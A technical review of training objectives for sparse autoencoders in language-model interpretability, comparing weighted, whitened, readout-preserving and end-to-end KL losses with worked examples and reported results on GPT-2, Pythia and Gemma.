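$$\mathcal{L}_{\Gamma} = \mathbb{E}\sum_k \gamma_k^2\, (x_k - \hat{x}_k)^2.$$

Weighting the reconstruction error changes $D^\top D$ in the gap to $D^\top \Gamma^2 D$, where $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of weights. In their conference slides, Cui and colleagues recommend weights near 1 for coordinates with a single meaning and smaller weights for coordinates that mix several features.

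The derivation of this rule contains an algebraic mistake. The entry for features $i$ and $j$ in the weighted matrix is

$$\big(D^\top \Gamma^2 D\big)_{ij} = \sum_k \gamma_k^2\, D_{ki} D_{kj},$$

but the paper prints $\gamma_i^2 \sum_k D_{ki} D_{kj}$, which gives each feature its own weight. That cannot be right, because there are more features than weights. The printed matrix is also not symmetric in general, while $D^\top \Gamma^2 D$ always is. The mistake matters because a weight on a coordinate applies to every feature with a component there. It can't reduce the interference between two features without also reducing the weight on their own errors.

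The three-feature example, which the paper uses to illustrate the rule, shows the consequence. The second coordinate holds the difference between two opposite features, so the rule calls for a smaller $\gamma_2$. The correct matrix is

$$D^\top \Gamma^2 D = \begin{pmatrix} \gamma_1^2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \gamma_2^2 & -\gamma_2^2 \\ 0 & -\gamma_2^2 & \gamma_2^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A smaller $\gamma_2$ shrinks the interference and the diagonal entries together. The code's error is $r = (0, 0.8, 0.8)$. Since $Dr = 0$, the reconstruction error is zero, so the weighted loss is 0 for every choice of weights. The true-feature loss is 1.28, so the gap stays at −1.28.

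In the example with directions 120 degrees apart, weights do change the gap, but not helpfully. The true code is $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$, the SAE returns $(0.3, 0, 0)$, and the reconstruction misses only in the first coordinate. The gap is

$$0.03\,\gamma_1^2 - 0.50.$$

With equal weights of 1, the gap is −0.47. Lowering $\gamma_1$ widens it towards −0.50. Raising $\gamma_1$ to about 4.1 closes it, but the code is still $(0.3, 0, 0)$ and the true-feature loss is still 0.50.

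Narrowing the gap is therefore the wrong goal. The weights don't appear in the true-feature loss, so for a given SAE they change only the training loss it is compared with. They can improve the code only by changing which SAE has the lowest training loss. A zero error stays zero under positive weights, so if some SAE can reconstruct every activation perfectly, the same SAEs are best with and without weights.

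Cui and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the diagonal weights with a triangular matrix, chosen to bring $D^\top \Gamma^\top \Gamma D$ as close to the identity as possible. A triangular matrix couldn't bring it very close either. With 200 features in 20 dimensions, the product has a rank of at most 20, so the squared entries of its difference from the identity must sum to at least 180, compared with 200 if every weight were zero.

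### Where weights can make a difference

Weights matter when some error is unavoidable, because they then affect where it falls. Omitting a feature that has no latent, fires with probability $p$ at strength $a$ and points along $f$ now costs

$$p\,a^2 \sum_k \gamma_k^2 f_k^2.$$

If a feature lies along a single coordinate, that coordinate's weight directly changes the error from omitting the feature. In the earlier comparison, omitting the rare, strong feature added an error of 0.02, and omitting the common, weak one added 0.008. If each feature had its own coordinate, setting $\gamma^2$ above 2.5 on the weak feature's coordinate alone would make omitting the weak feature add more error than omitting the strong one.

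Features in superposition are usually spread over many coordinates, so the sum is usually close to the average of $\gamma_k^2$ over all coordinates. If $\gamma_k^2$ is 1.5 in half of 768 coordinates and 0.5 in the other half, the error from omitting a feature in a random direction typically changes by only about 2.5%. The effect would be larger if the weights differed far more or the features lined up with the coordinates.

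### The evidence for weighted SAEs

The synthetic experiments mostly concern the theory of ordinary SAEs. Cui and colleagues trained SAEs on 200 features in 20 dimensions, then presented each feature alone and counted how many features activated each latent. The average number per latent fell when the features were sparser, when the SAE had more latents, and when it used JumpReLU or TopK instead of no activation function. This fits the theory loosely. At most 40 directions in 20 dimensions can avoid positive cosines with one another, so the theorems don't cover 200 features that each have a direction. Presenting features one at a time also leaves out the inputs on which the codes are supposed to fail. Weighted SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as ordinary ones on synthetic data.

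The evidence for weighting comes from experiments on real models. Cui and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on every layer of Pythia-160M. They set each weight to $\gamma_k = s_k^{\alpha}$. They describe $s_k$ as the variance of an SAE latent, but there is one weight per input coordinate, so $s_k$ must be the variance of that coordinate. To score a latent, one language model described the inputs that activated it most, and another used the description to predict whether the latent would fire on other inputs. The score is the percentage of correct predictions.

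| Layer | Ordinary SAE | Change at α = 0.5 | Change at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.7 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 74.1 | +3.5 | +4.8 |
| 2 | 76.7 | −0.3 | +4.6 |
| 3 | 77.8 | +0.1 | +6.8 |
| 4 | 78.5 | +0.8 | +5.4 |
| 5 | 79.5 | +0.1 | +3.8 |
| 6 | 79.3 | +0.5 | +4.6 |
| 7 | 77.8 | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| 8 | 74.6 | +4.0 | +6.9 |
| 9 | 75.6 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| 10 | 71.6 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| 11 | 72.5 | +0.1 | +1.0 |

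At $\alpha = 1$ the scores rose in all twelve layers, by an average of 3.8 points, with gains ranging from 0.8 to 6.9. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the average gain was 1.4 points, most of it from four layers, though in layers 9 and 10 this milder weighting did better than $\alpha = 1$. Each SAE has a single score, with no repeated runs, so the differences between layers may be mostly noise, but noise is less likely to explain gains in all twelve. With a different version of TopK, weighting also raised scores in the last three layers by 1.9 to 2.7 points.

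The vision experiment suits the method better because the image model's features line up with coordinates to some extent, so weighting a coordinate affects particular features. Cui and colleagues used a model whose training encourages each coordinate to have a single meaning. They weighted coordinates by semantic consistency, the share of a coordinate's top images that belong to the same class, and the SAE's latents then scored higher on the same measure. Weighting by variance gave a similar improvement.

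### Variance is a poor sign of a single meaning

Under the weighting rule, coordinates with a single meaning should get larger weights, and the language-model experiments use variance to identify them. But under the theory's own assumptions, variance ranks mixed coordinates above those with a single meaning. In the three-feature example, the coordinates are $a_1$ and $a_2 - a_3$. If the features are independent and have equal variance, $a_2 - a_3$ has twice the variance of $a_1$. With $\alpha = 1$, its weight $\gamma_k$ is twice as large, and its squared errors count four times as much.

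For the link between variance and meaning, Cui and colleagues cite Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, who wanted to find single-meaning neurons during training and suppress them, on the theory that large models do better with fewer. Their measure for a neuron's value $v$ on one input is

$$\phi = \frac{(v - \bar{v})^2}{s},$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the neuron's average and $s$ its variance. The variance is in the denominator. Compare a neuron that takes the value 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise with one that takes the value 1 on half of them. When active, the rare neuron has $\phi = 99$ and the common one has $\phi = 1$, yet their variances are 0.0099 and 0.25. The neuron that looks more specialised by this measure has the lower variance. Multiplying a neuron's values by ten would also raise its variance a hundredfold and leave $\phi$ unchanged. Wang and colleagues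 applied the measure to neurons after a nonlinear activation function, because they thought those more likely than the outputs of linear layers to have independent meanings.

Massive activations are further evidence against the proxy. Delisle and Tan showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that TopK SAEs split up the highest-variance direction in an affected model differently in each run.

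Variance weights would also make high-variance coordinates dominate the loss even more. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 1, ignoring the first adds 100 times as much to the ordinary squared error as ignoring the second. With $\alpha = 1$, it adds a million times as much to the weighted loss. An SAE trained on such a loss could concentrate on a few coordinates, and its latents might then be easier to describe only because they represent less of the activation. Interpretability scores could therefore rise without any improvement in feature recovery. Measuring how well the weighted SAEs preserve the language model's predictions would be a good way to check this.

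### Whitening before training

Whitening seems to do the opposite of variance weighting, yet it also improves some interpretability scores. Sarawatula and Klindt transform the activations so that every direction has the same variance, and the SAE encodes and reconstructs these whitened activations.

A simulation of two sparse sources mixed in two dimensions motivates whitening. It covered about a million pairs of directions and measured how sparse the resulting codes were and how well the directions matched the true ones. The sparsest codes came from the wrong directions without whitening and from nearly the right ones with it. Preprocessing removes the objective mismatch here, but this is an easy case because whitening makes the directions of uncorrelated sources perpendicular when there are no more sources than dimensions. In superposition there are too many features for all of their directions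 to become perpendicular.

The results on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B differ between ReLU and TopK SAEs. The table gives averages without and with whitening, and higher is better in every row.

| Measure | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's predictions preserved | 0.980 → 0.954 | 0.990 → 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 → 0.772 | 0.837 → 0.794 |
| Predicting concepts from one latent | 0.757 → 0.812 | 0.754 → 0.809 |
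| Removing unwanted correlations | 0.176 → 0.271 | 0.311 → 0.304 |
| Disrupting one concept without the others | 0.021 → 0.098 | 0.141 → 0.152 |

The last two rows test whether switching off selected latents has the intended effect. Whitening improved the results a great deal with ReLU but made no significant difference with TopK. The TopK comparison is more reliable because both versions use the same number of active latents. The ReLU SAEs used the same three penalty weights with and without whitening, but whitening changes the scale of the activations, so their sparsity probably changed too. Even with whitening, the ReLU SAEs did worse on both tests than TopK SAEs without it.

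Sarawatula and Klindt say that whitening gives every direction equal importance, but they still compute the squared error on the original scale. What whitening changes is how the sparsity rule treats different directions. Suppose dictionary columns have length one in the whitened space, and a feature of strength $a$ lies along a principal component with standard deviation $\sigma$. A latent of value $z$ then contributes $\sigma z$ to the reconstruction, and the loss for that feature under an L1 penalty is

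$$(a - \sigma z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

The best contribution is $\sigma z = a - \lambda/(2\sigma)$. Shrinkage is therefore 100 times as large for a component with a standard deviation of 0.1 as for one with a standard deviation of 10, whereas an ordinary SAE shrinks both equally. TopK has the opposite effect. The latent's value is $a/\sigma$, so features along weak components have larger values and fill more of the $k$ places.

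Predictions from one latent still improved about equally with both types. If whitening worked mainly by changing which directions the sparsity rule favours, the two types would probably respond differently. Sarawatula and Klindt also propose that whitening makes optimisation easier, which seems the better explanation.

### Scoring what a linear predictor can read

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds a second measure of error to the loss instead of choosing weights for coordinates. It measures how closely the predictions of linear predictors fitted to the reconstructions match those of linear predictors fitted to the original activations.

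Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $T$ activations, and let $y$ list the values of some variable for the same tokens, such as the sentiment of the text. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{T}\lVert Xw - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

and its predictions are $K_X y$, where

$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + T\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top.$$

The matrix $K_X$ is the ridge prediction operator, which maps any target $y$ to the predictions that the best ridge readout would make from $X$. For a reconstruction $\hat{X}$, the readout distortion of $y$ is $\lVert K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\, y \rVert^2$. Its average over random targets is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of $K_X - K_{\hat{X}}$.

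A proof with two tokens in two dimensions shows that neither squared error nor L0 determines which readouts the reconstruction preserves. Suppose the activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, $\lambda = 0.5$, and the dictionary has one latent for each axis.

| | First token | Second token | Squared error | L0 | Prediction for target (1, 0) | Prediction for target (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
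| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | | | (0.50, 0) | (0, 0.50) |
| Reconstruction A | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | (0.69, 0) | (0, 0.50) |
| Reconstruction B | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 1 | (0.50, 0) | (0, 0.69) |

A preserves the second target's readout exactly and changes the first target's readout by a squared distance of 0.037. B does the reverse. Training an SAE only on squared error and L0 would not favor either, even if only one of the targets mattered. Distortion means any change in the readout, even an improvement. A's prediction of 0.69 for the first target counts as distortion, although it is closer to the correct value of 1 than the original's 0.50.

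### A cost that levels off

The two measures differ most for directions with very high variance. Suppose the SAE could keep only a fixed number of directions and had to drop the rest entirely. Let $\sigma_i$ be the $i$-th singular value of $X$, so that $\sigma_i^2$ is the total squared length of the activations along the $i$-th principal direction. Dropping that direction costs

$$\sigma_i^2 \quad \text{in squared error, and} \quad \left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2 + T\lambda}\right)^2 \quad \text{in readout distortion}.$$

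| $\sigma_i^2 / T\lambda$ | Squared error, in units of $T\lambda$ | Readout distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.98 |

Once a direction is strong enough for a predictor to read easily, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the distortion. A direction such as PC1 in a model with massive activations could therefore never contribute much more to the distortion than any other readable direction.

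But the penalty for dropping a direction still rises with its variance, so minimizing either measure drops the lowest-variance directions first. Deshpande proves that under a simple limit on the number of directions, replacing squared error with the average over random targets doesn't change which directions the best reconstruction keeps. Any benefit for SAEs has to come from what this simplified problem leaves out, such as sparse codes, overlapping features or the path training takes.

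The order can change if some targets matter more than others. If targets that depend on direction $i$ have weight $\omega_i$, and the important targets line up with the principal directions, the penalty for dropping direction $i$ is multiplied by $\omega_i$. A direction at 1 in the table would take priority over one at 10 if its weight were more than 3.3 times as large. Deshpande tested such weights on synthetic data in which the features of interest were weaker than the others. Median distortion for the protected targets fell from 0.176 to 0.133, with a decrease in all ten runs, and squared error didn't get worse. To use this version, someone has to specify in advance which readouts matter.

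### Why squared error has to stay in the loss

Readout distortion alone would be a bad training loss. The operator $K_X$ depends only on the dot products between activations, so rotating every activation in the same way leaves it unchanged. Suppose a reconstruction rotates each two-dimensional activation by 90 degrees, so that $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. A newly fitted predictor would do as well as before, so the distortion would be zero. But the network's later layers have fixed weights, so they would respond to the wrong directions. The squared error for each activation would be twice its squared length, which is twice the error from outputting zero.

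Deshpande therefore keeps squared error and adds the distortion with a weight $\beta$:

$$\frac{\lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2} \;+\; \beta\, \frac{\lVert (K_X - K_{\hat{X}})\,Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_X Y \rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the columns of $Y$ are random targets, so this version needs no labels. The extra term made each SAE training step about 21% slower, not counting the time spent running the language model.

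### Better readouts on average, with exceptions

The main test used BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token, trained on GPT-2's activations after block 8. Deshpande used short preliminary runs on separate data to choose a $\beta$ of about 0.03, the smallest weight tried that reduced distortion by at least 10% without raising squared error by more than 1%. Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens. The two SAEs in each pair differed only in the loss.

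The new loss reduced readout distortion on held-out activations by 10.6%, 10.8% and 11.4%, and reduced squared error by 0.06–0.31%. Such consistent gains without an increase in squared error are good evidence that training with the squared-error loss had produced less accurate readouts than was possible at that level of error. Raising $\beta$ to 0.25 reduced distortion by about 24% but increased squared error by about 7%.

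Distortion was clearly lower under the new loss for 67–69% of random targets and clearly higher for 9–10%. Each target assigns random numbers to a group of 128 tokens, and the measure compares how predictors fit those same tokens. It therefore doesn't test whether a readout of a meaningful property, such as sentiment, would work equally well on new text.

Deshpande also tried fixed weightings of squared error. One that imitated the levelling-off penalty changed distortion by less than 1%, and a whitened error increased it by about 12%. The comparison doesn't settle whether a fixed weighting could do as well as the readout term, because none of these SAEs matched the squared error of the SAEs trained with that term.

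Preserving newly fitted readouts doesn't guarantee that GPT-2 itself will behave the same way. Deshpande put the reconstructions back into the model and compared its next-token predictions with the originals. On ordinary text, the KL divergence was 1.0–2.6% lower with the new loss than with squared error alone, although neither loss trains on the model's output. Despite this improvement, the new loss did worse on indirect-object prompts such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to", where the correct next word is "Anna". GPT-2 normally gets 99.7% of these right. In all three pairs of SAEs, its accuracy was lower with reconstructions from the new SAE than with those from the ordinary one, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

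The new loss also did not concentrate concepts in fewer latents. On Pythia-160M, Deshpande trained one pair of SAEs with nearly equal error and sparsity, and fitted predictors for 113 labelled tasks using at most five latents each. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was 0.004 lower with the new loss. The difference was tiny but appeared with all ten random seeds of the predictors. When the predictors could use all the latents, the two SAEs did about equally well.

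## Training on the network's output

A newly fitted predictor can use directions that the network ignores, so a more direct test of a reconstruction is to substitute it for the original activation and measure how much the network's predictions change. Researchers usually report the loss gap, which is the resulting increase in the language model's next-token loss. The gap can be large. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) recall in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* that inserting a TopK SAE into GPT-4 made it predict only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. End-to-end training includes this kind of damage in the SAE's loss.

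### Errors of equal length, unequal damage

In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared the reconstruction errors of GPT-2 SAEs with random errors of the same length. He measured how much each changed the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. The KL divergence from the SAE errors was about 2 to 4.5 times that from the random errors. Shortening the original activations to the length of the reconstructions barely changed the predictions, so shrinkage was not the cause.

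A simple approximation shows how two errors of equal length can do such different amounts of damage. For a small error $e = \hat{x} - x$,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top G(x)\, e,$$

where the matrix $G(x)$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction at the activation $x$. Suppose the predictions respond equally to 250 of 1,000 perpendicular directions and not at all to the other 750. On average, a random error has only a quarter of its squared length in the sensitive directions, so an error that lies entirely within them raises the KL divergence four times as much. SAE errors could easily be of this kind. They consist of whatever the SAE missed in real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others.

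*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) tested this explanation with more realistic random errors. They drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and moved the activation along the difference between the two. In layer 6, these errors did nearly as much damage as SAE errors of the same length, though the match was worse in some other layers. SAE errors therefore don't seem unusually harmful compared with other errors in directions where activations vary. Squared error is still a flawed objective, because two errors of equal length add the same amount to the loss even if one changes the predictions several times as much.

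The differences in effect between error directions can be much larger than Gurnee's averages. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found only a weak correlation between the length of a random error and its effect on the next-token loss. An error's effect could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction.

SAE errors are also partly systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs mostly perform poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. This suggests that a simple correction might remove some of the errors, though it doesn't show that they are harmful.

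### Three losses

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues compared three ways to train an SAE at layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the original activation at layer $k$, and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ the activation there when the SAE's output has replaced the original at layer $l$. Let $y$ and $\hat{y}$ be the network's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. The losses are

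$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \lVert x^{(l)} - \hat{x}^{(l)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2.$$

The first loss is the ordinary one for a local SAE. The second trains an end-to-end SAE, which only has to preserve the network's predictions. The third adds a downstream term, the squared error at all later layers. Neither end-to-end loss includes the error at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can leave out variation that the later layers discard. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

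Under squared error, leaving out a feature that is active with probability $q$, at strength $a$ and in direction $f$, costs about $q\,a^2$. If the feature's effect is small enough for the approximation above, the KL term changes this to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, q\, a^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[ f^\top G(x) f \big],$$

averaged over the inputs where the feature is active. Two features with the same frequency and strength can now have very different costs, and a feature with no effect on the predictions costs nothing to omit. The KL term thus acts as a reweighted reconstruction error whose weights come from the network and change with each input. Fixed weights on coordinates can't do this when features overlap.

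### Fewer active latents in GPT-2

Braun and colleagues trained all three types on GPT-2, starting with 46,080 latents. The table compares three SAEs from layer 6 with similar loss gaps. A latent counts as live if it fires at least once in 500,000 tokens. The last column gives the average length of a reconstruction as a fraction of the original activation's length, leaving out the first token of each text.

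| SAE | L0 | Live latents | Loss gap | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The local SAE needed 2.5 times as many active latents as the end-to-end one to reach the same loss gap. At equal L0, both end-to-end versions had a gap less than 45% as large as the local SAE's. Results in layers 2 and 10 were similar. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra computation doesn't explain the advantage, because a larger dictionary or twice as much training data barely improved the local SAE.

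If a faithful SAE is one that preserves the network's predictions with few latents, this is strong evidence of objective mismatch, because an SAE of the same form and sparsity could do much better than the one local training found. SAEs trained with the downstream term also had about the same automated interpretability scores as local SAEs with a similar L0.

In layer 10, for example, the local SAE used latents to represent variation that GPT-2 hardly uses and that the SAE with the downstream term dropped. One cluster contained 593 latents from the local SAE and only two from the other. Its latents pointed away from PC1, the direction of the massive activations on the first token. To test whether PC1 mattered elsewhere, Braun and colleagues replaced each later token's PC1 component with one from another text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading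 principal components. The SAE with the downstream term reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly on the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly on later tokens (0.26).

Some of the advantage may be an artefact of the L1 penalty. GPT-2 normalises the length of its activations before each layer uses them, so an end-to-end SAE can reduce the penalty by making its output much shorter, without changing the predictions much. The local SAE would incur a large squared error for doing the same, so L1 shrinkage probably hurts it more. Comparisons between TopK SAEs avoid this problem.

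### Another route to the same output

The SAE trained on KL divergence alone had much larger errors than the local SAE at every later layer, although the two had the same loss gap. It also learned quite different features when trained with another random seed, while the other two types of SAE learned similar features across seeds. Braun and colleagues conclude that many sets of features can produce the same predictions by different routes through the network.

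A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the next layer has two units, A and B, which copy the first and second coordinates of the activation, and the output depends only on their sum. On real text the second coordinate is always zero, so the network uses only A. Now let the SAE move part of the signal to the second coordinate, turning $(a, 0)$ into

$$\big(sa,\; (1-s)a\big).$$

The sum is still $a$, so the KL divergence is zero for every $s$. With TopK, all of these solutions are equally good, and different seeds could find different ones.

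With an L1 penalty, the wrong solutions have lower loss than the right one. Dictionary directions have length one, so the latent's value is the length of this vector, $a\sqrt{s^2 + (1-s)^2}$. It equals $a$ at $s = 1$, where the SAE uses only A, as the network does, but only $0.71a$ at $s = 0.5$. The loss is therefore lowest when the latent uses A and B equally, even though the network never uses B. This is objective mismatch, because the SAE could have used $(a, 0)$ at the same L0.

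The downstream term corrects most of it. The next layer's squared error is $2(1-s)^2a^2$, which is zero only at $s = 1$. With one downstream layer in the loss and small $\lambda$, the best share to send through B falls to about $\lambda/(2\beta a)$, leaving a slight bias much like shrinkage. This fits the GPT-2 results, where the downstream term brought errors in later layers close to those of the local SAE and made features more consistent between seeds.

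Braun and colleagues acknowledge that penalising errors in later activations may encourage the SAE to keep less important features, because those activations also contain variation that doesn't affect the predictions.

Braun and colleagues also respond to the objection that researchers had been using the loss gap to judge SAEs and, by Goodhart's law, it stops being a good measure once it becomes a training target. They reply that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly. This is a good defence if the aim is to reproduce the network's predictions with few latents, but it is weaker if the aim is to find the features the network uses, since their own experiments produced different sets of features with about the same loss gap. A low loss gap also provides little independent evidence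 that the features are right if the SAE was trained to achieve it.

### Whether the features have stronger effects

Lee and Heimersheim tested whether moving an activation along an end-to-end latent's direction changes the predictions more than moving it along a local latent's, as might be expected if end-to-end training finds functionally important features. They used the layer 6 GPT-2 SAEs with an L0 of about 30. Latents trained on KL divergence alone had the weakest effects. Those trained with the downstream term also had weaker effects than local latents over short distances, though the difference shrank at greater distances. All three types had stronger effects than random directions.

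Lee and Heimersheim suggest that purely end-to-end latents point more evenly in all directions, including ones to which GPT-2 is less sensitive. They also warn that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs explain more of the network's performance at that L0. The result is also limited because they added only latents that were inactive in the text. End-to-end training rewards latents for what they contribute when active, and a latent for closing brackets may matter a lot inside brackets and very little elsewhere. The result is a good reason not to assume that these latents are better for steering, but it doesn't show that they are less important where they are normally active.

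### Choosing latents by their gradients

Gradient SAEs use information about the output without adding it to the loss. Olmo and colleagues keep the squared reconstruction error of a TopK SAE and change only the rule for choosing the $k$ active latents. The rule ranks latents by

$$z_j \big( 1 + \beta\, \lvert d_j^\top \nabla_x \ell \rvert \big),$$

where $z_j$ is the latent's value before selection, $d_j$ is its direction and $\ell$ is the language model's next-token loss. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ estimates how quickly that loss changes as the activation moves. A latent with a modest value can therefore replace a stronger one if its direction matters more.

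Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to $10^5$, which offsets the small size of the gradients. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the average of $\lvert d_j^\top \nabla_x \ell \rvert$ for groups of their latents was between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the gradient typically has two to three times as much weight as the plain value. A latent with a value of 1.0 and a gradient term of 1 × 10⁻⁵ scores 2.0, so it ranks below one with a value of 0.6 and a gradient term of 4 × 10⁻⁵, which scores 3.0.

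At the same sparsity, gradient SAEs had about the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs and a slightly smaller loss gap. Their advantage was larger in steering. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the tokens its direction most directly promotes, then added that direction to unrelated activations. With gradient SAE latents, those tokens gained on average more than five times as much probability as with TopK latents, and other tokens gained less. The strongest latents of each type were about equally effective, so most of the difference came from gradient SAEs having fewer latents that did almost nothing. Human raters found the two types similarly easy to interpret.

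Computing $\ell$ for the selection rule requires the actual next token, so the active latents can depend on a token the model has not yet received. This could help gradient SAEs achieve a smaller loss gap, and it makes them hard to use for monitoring a model while it generates text. It doesn't affect the steering comparison, which uses only the latents' directions.

Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes. If the network's predictions barely change near an activation but change sharply further away, a latent can have a small gradient even though removing it completely would affect the predictions substantially.

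### A short fine-tune

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit of end-to-end training doesn't require much of it. Training begins with squared error as usual, and only the last 25 million tokens use the combined loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big( \text{MSE} + \alpha\, \text{KL} \big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}},$$

with $\alpha$ recomputed for every batch. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, for example, $\alpha$ is 500 and both terms equal 200. The total always equals the squared error, so a sparsity penalty chosen for the first stage still has about the right weight. Fixed weights would be harder to choose, because the ratio between the two errors ranged from 50 to 1,000 in Karvonen's experiments.

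The optimiser has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, since otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out. The gradient is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MSE} \cdot \nabla\big( \log \text{MSE} + \log \text{KL} \big),$$

which means that reducing either error by 1% is worth the same. Fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same next-token loss but a much larger squared error, as one would expect if there are other routes to the same output.

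The combined loss reduced the loss gap by 20–50% on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents on Gemma, the short fine-tune matched or beat SAEs trained on both terms from the start and took about half the time. With 20 active latents, it did worse and had not converged. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also reports that KL fine-tuning can help transcoders, which are SAE-like networks that predict a layer's output from its input.

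Results on SAEBench, a set of tests of how useful latents are, were less clear. Fine-tuning ReLU SAEs made single latents better at predicting known concepts but worse at removing unwanted correlations. TopK SAEs changed less, and in no consistent direction. SAEs trained on both terms from the start did notably worse on several tests despite similar next-token losses, perhaps because they learned different features. Karvonen also suggests that the cause could be less varied batches, since end-to-end training has to process tokens in their original order. But fine-tuning with batches 16 times as large made little difference to the scores.

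### Changing the language model instead

Chen and colleagues reduced the loss gap without changing the SAE. They kept a trained SAE fixed and adjusted the language model around it with low-rank adapters, which add a small correction to each weight matrix:

$$W_0 x \;\to\; W_0 x + ABx.$$

$A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, so the correction has few parameters. Training adjusts only these matrices so that the model's predictions with the SAE inserted move closer to its original predictions.

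After 15 million tokens, the adapters reduced the loss gap of published Gemma SAEs by 30–55%. Adapting only the layer right after the SAE gave 88% of the reduction from adapting all later layers. The improvement didn't seem to come from the network computing its output in a different way, because activations in later layers moved slightly closer to the originals. However, the loss rose on 37% of tokens.

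The adapters are especially useful for studying several layers together, because errors from multiple SAEs build up quickly. Inserting seven SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B raised its next-token loss to 7.83, and the adapters brought it down to 2.78. But this lower loss is weak evidence that the SAEs found the original model's features, because the adapters change the model to suit the SAEs.

### Whether the features were right all along

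Fine-tuning the SAE and adapting the language model seem to fix largely the same problem. Karvonen found that combining the methods improved results little more than fine-tuning alone. A small linear correction to the SAE's output achieved about 60% of the gain. Low-rank adapters on the SAE's weights achieved more than half of it with a rank of only 2.

A rank-2 change to the decoder can shift every latent's direction, but all the shifts lie in the same two-dimensional plane. That isn't enough to replace thousands of wrong features with right ones, so at least half of the gain seems to come from correcting a simple error that many latents share. This also fits the finding that a linear function can predict much of an SAE's error.

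Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error learn meaningful features and have an easily correctable source of error. The evidence that the error is easy to correct is strong, but it doesn't follow that the features are meaningful. Fine-tuning left 50–80% of the loss gap, some of which could come from missing or mixed features. The end-to-end experiments on GPT-2 also showed that SAEs with similar loss gaps can have very different dictionaries.

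More importantly, some wrong features produce no loss gap. In the absorption example, the true dictionary and the merged one both reconstruct every activation exactly, so the KL divergence and the error at every later layer are zero. The merged dictionary is sparser, so all three of Braun and colleagues' losses are lower for it. The same is true of the wrong code in the example with two opposite features. End-to-end training changes how heavily different reconstruction errors are penalized, so it doesn't correct SAEs that reconstruct the activation exactly.

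### Important for the output or used by the network

A direction can affect the output even if the network doesn't normally use it. In the example with units A and B, removing the SAE's mixed latent would destroy the prediction, so the latent would appear important in an ablation test even though the network never sends anything through B.

Training on the network's output can also lead an SAE to omit features that the network computes. Suppose a network stores the same fact in two features, $u$ and $v$, and its output depends on whichever is larger. If both equal 1, removing either one doesn't change the output. An SAE trained on KL divergence and sparsity would keep only one, although the network computes both and its output would depend on the second if the first were absent. The downstream term could help, but only if the two features remained separate in later layers.

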